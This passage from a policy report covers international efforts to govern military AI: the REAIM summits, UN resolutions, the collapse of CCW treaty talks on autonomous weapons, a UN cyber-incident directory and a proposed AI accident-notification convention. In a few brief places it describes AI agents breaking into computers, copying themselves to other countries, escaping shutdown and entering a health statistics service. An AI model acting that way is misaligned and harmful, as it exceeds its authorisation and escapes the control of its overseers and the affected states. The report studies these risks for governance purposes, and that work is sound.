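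- Create a central network of experts to help states that lack their own.

According to RSIS, governments at A Coruña took up the recommendations on law and on national policy but left out the other three. This slightly understates what they adopted, because the text also encourages regional knowledge hubs and directories of contacts, which would serve some of the purposes of the proposed expert network. RSIS was not surprised by the omissions, since nuclear powers do not want conditions on their arsenals and new institutions cost money.

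The nuclear recommendation is weaker than it looks because the commissioners would also accept national policy declarations, which are seldom legally binding, in place of an international agreement. They also list Russia among the nuclear powers that have already committed to human control, but the documents they cite cover only the United States, China, Britain and France.

Their technical advice is less eye-catching but probably more useful. They recommend logging every human intervention, the model's settings, its software patches and its outputs, and retesting a system after any significant update. If an autonomous boat swerved in front of a rival's destroyer, the leaders of the state that owned it could use these logs to learn within hours, before commenting on the incident, whether an officer had ordered the turn and when engineers had last changed the software.

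### Has anyone changed what they do?

There is very little public evidence that voluntary principles have changed how any armed force behaves. No state seems to have announced that it delayed, redesigned or cancelled an AI system because of a REAIM document or the Declaration.

Much of the Declaration describes what its first supporters were already doing. Steene and Jenks trace the measure on bias to the Pentagon's existing ethical principles and note that it closely resembles NATO's. They cite the review process in Directive 3000.09 as an existing example of senior oversight. This was a sensible way to draft a text that allies would accept, but it also means an American or NATO official could truthfully report full compliance without changing anything.

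A better candidate is JSP 936, a directive that Britain's defence ministry published in November 2024, two months after the Seoul summit. It sets rules for making AI systems dependable and keeping records that auditors can follow, and GC REAIM cites it as a national example. But Britain had published its own principles for defence AI in June 2022, eight months before the first summit, so it may well have issued the directive without the summits. The talks probably did more for countries that started with no policy. If so, the evidence would be in procurement manuals that few researchers study, such as those of Ghana or Panama.

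The American case is discouraging. Mortelmans said in 2024 that it was important the Declaration was "not just a piece of paper", but less than a year later its working groups had stopped. When Pete Hegseth put speed ahead of testing in January 2026, no foreign government could hold him to the Declaration, which his department had helped write. Directive 3000.09 has outlasted the diplomacy, although the directive's revision may weaken it too.

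Supporters can't yet point to a clear success, but that doesn't prove the principles have done nothing. Three years is a short time in military procurement, where a new ship or aircraft can take more than ten, and armed forces have good reasons to keep quiet about a system that failed its tests. In *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, Horowitz and Kahn, who favour the summits, describe armed forces as deploying AI under "a patchwork of haphazard policies", if they have any policies at all.

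### Rivals who sign different texts

Mark Montgomery, a retired American admiral, objected in 2024 that the countries he worried about most were not taking part in the Declaration, according to TheBlaze, a conservative American outlet. China, Russia and India had not joined.

The same problem appeared at A Coruña, where Spain's list of endorsers includes Ukraine but not Russia, Pakistan but not India, South Korea but not North Korea, and Armenia but not Azerbaijan. If an Indian drone strayed across the Line of Control in Kashmir, Pakistan could not point to a standard that both countries had accepted. The Call to Action, the vaguest of the documents, is the only one that both the United States and China have endorsed.

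Greece and Turkey are an exception, since both signed. They are NATO allies, but their fighters collided over the Aegean in 2006, killing a Greek pilot, and both now fly drones there. The text could serve as a common standard between two countries that might clash.

The usual reply to Montgomery is that willing states can set expectations for everyone else. CNAS called the Declaration "a blueprint for a growing consensus". The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines shows that states can influence those that don't join. The United States never joined, but it stopped exporting such mines and hardly used them for decades, partly because so many of its allies had given them up. But such expectations can weaken. In 2024 the United States agreed to send anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, and the next year Finland, Poland and the Baltic states, which feared Russia, announced that they were leaving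 the treaty.

The comparison with the mine treaty makes the AI texts look stronger than they are. Violations of the mine treaty are easier to see, because mines can be found in the ground and journalists can photograph the people they injure, while a skipped software test leaves no such evidence. The mine treaty also contained a plain ban, while a government could claim to have met a standard of "appropriate" testing after almost any test. The expectations in the AI texts are therefore likely to spread fairly well among allies, who share equipment and can ask to see each other's records, but poorly to a rival such as China, which mostly builds its own weapons and doesn't share its records.

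Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, described governments as caught in a "prisoner's dilemma", in which each would like responsible limits but fears accepting them alone. This is true of limits that slow an army down, but much less true of training crews or keeping logs, because an admiral wants the fleet's drones to work whether or not the enemy's do. Such measures are worth adopting even if rivals don't sign, and they make up most of the A Coruña text.

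Horowitz and Kahn therefore want middle powers to continue without waiting for Washington or Beijing, and to take over the training and advice that the Declaration's working groups had begun. Horowitz is not a neutral judge, since he worked on these questions at the Pentagon and served on the commission. Just Security is more pessimistic, arguing that a worldwide norm has become harder to achieve now that no major military power is strongly engaged.

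Kenya will host the next summit in Nairobi on 7 and 8 April 2027. Harjani hopes its main aim will not be to produce a fourth document, and suggests working groups on specific problems, a permanent forum for companies, and more regional training. One of those groups could take up the clause on crisis communication. Greece and Turkey have a military hotline, which NATO helped them set up in 2020, and they could try using it when drones malfunction.

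## Military AI at the United Nations

Governments that dislike a REAIM document can skip the summit or decline to sign. At the United Nations they are already members, and each has one vote in the General Assembly, including Russia, which the Dutch did not invite to the REAIM summit in The Hague. The Assembly deals with military AI in general and, separately, with AI in nuclear command. Talks on autonomous weapons take place under a treaty with its own members and rules, and any member can block a decision.

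### Military AI in the General Assembly

In December 2024 the General Assembly passed its first resolution on AI in the military domain, drafted by the Netherlands and South Korea, the hosts of the first two REAIM summits. It affirmed that international law applies to military AI and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views on the opportunities and dangers, with a focus on systems other than lethal autonomous weapons. Governments could therefore discuss uses such as targeting advice, intelligence analysis and logistics without interfering with the talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva.

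The resolution passed by 159 votes to 2, with five abstentions. The United States and China both voted yes, although China had declined to endorse the REAIM text in Seoul three months earlier. China had little to lose by supporting the resolution, since General Assembly resolutions on such matters are recommendations, and it wants the UN to be the main place where governments discuss AI. Russia and North Korea voted no. Russia prefers to keep the subject in the expert group on autonomous weapons, where it has a veto. India did not oppose this resolution, but a year earlier it had voted against one on autonomous weapons for much the same reason as Russia.

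António Guterres, the Secretary-General, published the replies in mid-2025 and recommended that states begin a dedicated process. Late that year the Assembly passed a second resolution, which the United States opposed under Trump after supporting the first under Biden. The second resolution arranged informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026, open to companies, scientists and campaigners as well as governments. No single government could veto the exchanges because they had no text to agree on, but they also committed nobody to anything.

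The major powers have been more willing to support research. In the summer of 2026 UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, opened a centre on AI, peace and security. Robin Geiss, the institute's head, said that the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France had all helped to pay for it, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026). In October the centre started a forum on military AI, work on voluntary guidelines for companies, and a project on misuse by armed groups. Geiss was vague about what the forum would do. The funding is nonetheless one of the few things the five countries have done together on military AI, perhaps because it does not oblige them to accept the centre's conclusions.

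### AI in nuclear command

In late 2025, the UN General Assembly passed a resolution on AI in nuclear command, control and communications, the systems that warn leaders of an attack, inform their decisions and carry their orders. Roughly 115 states voted for it in committee and more than 40 abstained. The United States and Russia voted against it.

Washington had been promising human control over nuclear weapons since 2022 and had persuaded China to accept a narrower version in Lima. The American vote may mean that it supports the rule but does not want the Assembly to write it. States without nuclear weapons cast most of the votes in the Assembly, and many of them see rules on command systems as a step towards abolishing the weapons. The resolution also covers far more equipment than the Lima statement, which concerns only the decision to launch.

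The practical danger lies in that wider scope. Geiss told reporters that AI is entering early warning and reconnaissance bit by bit, and that "it's quite difficult to say at which point we're actually really losing control." A rule about the whole system might cover this change, but no one could tell whether governments were following it unless they revealed how their warning networks operate.

The Assembly has outvoted the nuclear powers before. In 2017, 122 states adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons, after negotiations that the Assembly had authorised, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. A majority can make it more embarrassing to automate a launch system, but the governments that run such systems stayed outside the majority.

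### A draft that everyone can veto

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty, restricts particular weapons through five separate protocols. Its 128 parties have been discussing lethal autonomous weapons since 2014. They decide by consensus, which in UN practice means that nobody formally objects. A government can therefore join a consensus without strongly supporting the text, and can attach its own interpretation. According to a UN transcript, when the expert group was finishing its report in September 2026, Turkey announced that it would join the consensus only on a "clear understanding" about the set of elements in the text.

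Since 2023, the group had been working under instructions to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (UN, 2025), without prejudging what kind of instrument that would be. Delegates could therefore spend three years drafting clauses without deciding whether they were writing a treaty.

Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch diplomat who chaired the talks, revised a draft text as they went on. The December 2025 version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), defines an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. This is close to the Pentagon's definition and much broader than China's class of unacceptable weapons, which is defined by five features. The radar-hunting munition that can be called back until it dives would meet the draft's definition. The draft also stated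 that no part of it had reached consensus until all of it had, so agreement on the definition was provisional.

Delegates found it harder to agree on what people must do once a weapon meets the definition. The draft's phrase was "context-appropriate human judgment and control". Reaching Critical Will's *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) describes the debate over its meaning in September 2025. The phrase combines the Pentagon's preferred word, "judgment", with the "control" that many other governments want. "Context-appropriate" gives commander​s flexibility, which is sensible for weapons as different as a ship's last line of defensive guns and a loitering drone, but it postpones deciding which contexts allow less control.

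At that meeting, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. By then the United States and Russia had weakened the text considerably, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). Løvold writes for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and much of this account of the closed meetings depends on what delegates told him.

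### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The convention's parties met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 for a review conference, held every five years or so, to decide what should follow. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiation in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year. A draft by Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, allowed more time, with 15 days in each of the next two years (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

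Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. A clear majority still backed the idea of a binding protocol by 2028, and supporters spent the rest of the week weakening the proposal to win over Russia and the United States. The table shows the wording as Løvold reports it.

| Stage | What states would do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; a protocol or an "instrument or instruments" |
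| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", largely to specify and codify existing law |
| About 2 am on Saturday | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| 3.30 am | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

Nobody seemed to know what a "framework protocol" was. The head of the Russian delegation reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations, and more concessions could not change that position.

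The conference ended just before 5 am, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises Guardian reporting. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the expert group will work on an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and that states will decide whether it should be binding only after it is drafted.

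The United States favoured voluntary norms, while Russia maintained that the laws of war already cover autonomous weapons. Those laws do apply, and they already forbid commanders to launch weapons that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians. The seven countries and their supporters replied that the laws were written for attacks in which people choose the targets. They have a point, since a rule requiring commanders to cancel an attack if they discover a mistake is hard to apply when nobody is watching.

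Switzerland, which presided, called the result a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted it, and Beatrice Fihn of Lex International told ABC News, in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), that states were "pushing the can down the road for two more years." The new instructions go further on paper, because delegates are now to elaborate the instrument itself and not just formulate elements of one. In practice, many of the same delegates will be debating many of the same clauses. Russia and the United States gave up nothing, since either can still refuse the result in 2028.

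### How many states want a treaty

Both sides could cite figures in their favour. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for an Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, told Newsweek that 130 countries support a binding instrument and only about a dozen oppose one (Edwards, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, 2026). During the conference, the coalition counted 98 states that supported negotiating such an instrument or were open to it. Only 50 had joined a 22 October call for a strict negotiating mandate (Bot Mutiny, *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons*, 2026).

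Fewer countries support a commitment as it becomes more specific. A government gives up almost nothing by voting for an Assembly resolution, and some of the countries that voted for one don't belong to the CCW and had no say in November. Britain, for example, did not join the call for a strict mandate, although it has published its own rules for dependable military AI.

Although these totals don't change the outcome under consensus, where one refusal has the same effect as 60, they affect what supporters do next. A government that knows it has a hundred allies can consider taking the subject to a forum that decides by vote.

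### Choosing another forum

The CCW's consensus process has produced real rules. In 1995 its parties banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them widely, and the United States, Russia and China have all accepted the ban. The Guardian reported that the convention has produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years, which is largely correct, although a 2003 protocol obliges states to clear unexploded munitions after a war. Blinding lasers were easier to ban because no major power was relying on them. Autonomous drones, by contrast, are in use in Ukraine, and both Washington and Moscow expect to need more of them.

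Majorities frustrated by consensus rules have taken negotiations elsewhere before. Canada and its partners negotiated the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines after CCW states had agreed only to limit them. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a UN conference that required consensus. Its supporters took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it within a week with more than 150 votes in favour.

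The later history of the arms trade treaty is less encouraging. China abstained in 2013 but joined in 2020. Russia never joined, and the United States signed but later announced that it would not ratify. A treaty on autonomous weapons made this way would probably have clear prohibitions and many members, but would apply to few of the drones that might start a war between great powers. Løvold thinks states that want to protect people from these weapons will now have to look outside the CCW. That may well be right for campaigners mainly worried about civilians in smaller wars, because most armies do not belong to great powers. But an American captain who meets a Chinese autonomous boat needs a rule that both countries have accepted, even if it is weak.

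Russia can refuse a binding treaty and still help to agree a directory of telephone numbers, as it did for cyber incidents.

### A directory for cyber incidents

In 2015 a UN group of governmental experts recommended that states create a directory of contacts for serious incidents involving computer networks. The UN opened the Global Points of Contact Directory nine years later, in May 2024, and about 120 states had joined by mid-2025.

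The UN's disarmament office maintains the directory, a protected website. Each participating government may name a diplomatic contact, usually in its foreign ministry, and a technical one, often in its national computer emergency team. When an attack seems to come from another country, officials can look up their counterparts and ask for information or help. Governments join voluntarily and are not obliged to answer requests. The UN does not investigate incidents or decide who caused them.

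The disarmament office regularly sends test messages, called pings, and asks contacts to confirm receipt. In 2025 it also ran a simulation in which contacts practised messaging each other about an imaginary incident. It has drafted an optional template so that messages from different countries look roughly alike. The pings serve the same purpose as the test messages did on the Moscow hotline, though they are far less frequent, and they can reveal that an official has changed jobs or that an address no longer works. They are poor evidence of how contacts would behave in a crisis, because a duty officer who can confirm a test message may still need a minister's permission to answer a real accusation.

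The directory came from a working group of all UN members that also decided by consensus. Digital Watch's *Agenda item 5* (2025) reports that the group finished in July 2025 by agreeing on a permanent body for talks on cyber security. So rivals could reach consensus even when relations between Russia and the West were bad, though on a directory that left every government free to ignore messages sent through it.

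States could use the directory for many AI incidents under its current rules. The agent in B's port was breaking into computers, so B could report a cyber incident whether or not a person was behind it. B could also use the directory to contact the third country where a copy of the agent was running, which it could not do through its two-way channel with A.

The emergency team that answers knows how to block a network address, but it may not know which laboratory has lost a model or how to judge a developer's claim that the model has been switched off. The directory is also unsuitable for an incident such as a naval drone swerving at a destroyer, since neither contact is likely to know what the fleet is doing. Some AI failures don't involve networks, such as a model giving a criminal workable instructions for making a toxin.

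Governments could solve part of this without negotiating. Each chooses its own contacts, so a state could name an official who also has the emergency numbers of its AI developers. Adding a separate AI category for all states would be harder, because diplomats would first have to agree on what an AI incident is and whether military ones count. They could avoid most of that argument by adding an optional line to the message template on whether an autonomous agent is suspected and whether anyone can stop it.

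### Two governments or all of them

R. David Edelman, of the Brookings side of the unofficial US-China dialogue, appeared on stage with Xiao Qian of Tsinghua at UNIDIR's conference on AI, security and ethics in Geneva in June 2026. In a Brookings Institution podcast afterwards, he said attendees wanted a global discussion and were also anxious about where the US-China relationship was heading. He said countries with fewer resources feel that they are "receivers, not givers of the rules of AI".

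Countries other than the United States and China have good reason to want a voice, because two great powers can easily write a procedure for warning each other that leaves out everyone else. A channel between Washington and Beijing would not have covered the OpenAI model that got into an Australian health statistics service in June 2026. If a Chinese and an American drone collide off the Philippines, the wreckage may land on a Philippine fishing boat.

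Multilateral rules can also survive a breakdown in relations between two states. Beijing cancelled its maritime safety talks with Washington after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, but the two navies could still use the signals in the multilateral code for encounters at sea, since doing so didn't require a meeting. Rivals that have stopped answering each other's calls also still attend the same UN meetings. A Chinese diplomat can speak to an American in a corridor in Geneva without either government having to announce that talks have resumed. Such contact is slow, and would help more in the weeks after an incident than during the first night.

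Supporters of bilateral talks usually argue first that they are faster. The Beijing summit in May 2026 and the agreement on an AI incident channel were four months apart, while the CCW has discussed autonomous weapons for more than 12 years. This comparison overstates what the two presidents have achieved, because they have announced a channel but have not shown that it works, and a list of contacts is a much smaller agreement than a ban on weapons. Edelman worries that if national governments cannot keep up with AI, international organisations may do worse.

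Secrecy is a stronger argument for talks between two governments. An American officer might admit to one Chinese counterpart that a type of drone has a faulty sensor. No officer would say so in front of 128 delegations, because some represent countries that would want to shoot the drone down. Two governments also bring fewer unrelated disputes to the talks. UN members do not easily agree even on the UN's own role. In November 2026 the United States and the European Union objected to a draft affirming the UN's part in discussions of non-military AI. An Assembly committee still approved it, with 79 states in favour, 57 against and 47 abstaining, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). But some pairs of governments have many disputes of their own, and the United States and China brought export controls, Taiwan and naval patrols into their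 bilateral talks.

Edelman expects the US-China conversation to stay "at the forefront" of the global conversation on AI because the two countries have the most to gain and lose, with international bodies working alongside them. The two governments can work both bilaterally and through the UN, and China says it wants to do both. Trump's opposition to global regulation makes work through the UN much less certain.

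### An IAEA for AI

In the hallways of the conference, where the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) spoke, Edelman heard someone say that the world needs an equivalent agency for AI. Edelman called the idea powerful and very clear but thought that a single agency for so many concerns was "a tall order". At the UN, "intergovernmental" generally means that companies and campaigners are not invited. Private firms built most of modern AI, unlike the first nuclear weapons, which states built, so an intergovernmental agency for AI could lack the people who understand the technology.

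Military AI would also be hard to inspect. IAEA inspectors can weigh uranium, seal a container and later check whether the seal is intact. A model is a set of files that someone can copy in minutes, and inspectors who sealed one copy would learn nothing about the others. They might do better with the large data centres where companies train frontier models, which are hard to hide, but locating the chips would not reveal what a navy's software does.

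The IAEA's work on accidents is a closer match. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet Union did not announce the accident until 28 April, after workers at a Swedish power station had found fallout on their shoes. That September, governments adopted a convention on early notification. It requires a state to inform countries that an accident may affect, either directly or through the IAEA, when radioactive material is likely to cross a border. The convention does not require states to report accidents with nuclear weapons, but they may do so voluntarily, and the five recognised nuclear powers said they would.

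A similar convention for AI could require states to give notice when nobody can stop a civilian system and it has reached, or may reach, another country's infrastructure. Military incidents would be left to voluntary notices and bilateral lines. The convention would not need inspectors or an agreed definition of an autonomous weapon. It would depend on developers telling their governments in time and on states reporting failures themselves, since no outside monitor would detect them the way a Swedish power station detected fallout from Chernobyl. Governments wrote the nuclear convention in less than five months, while farmers in several countries were still discarding contaminated milk.
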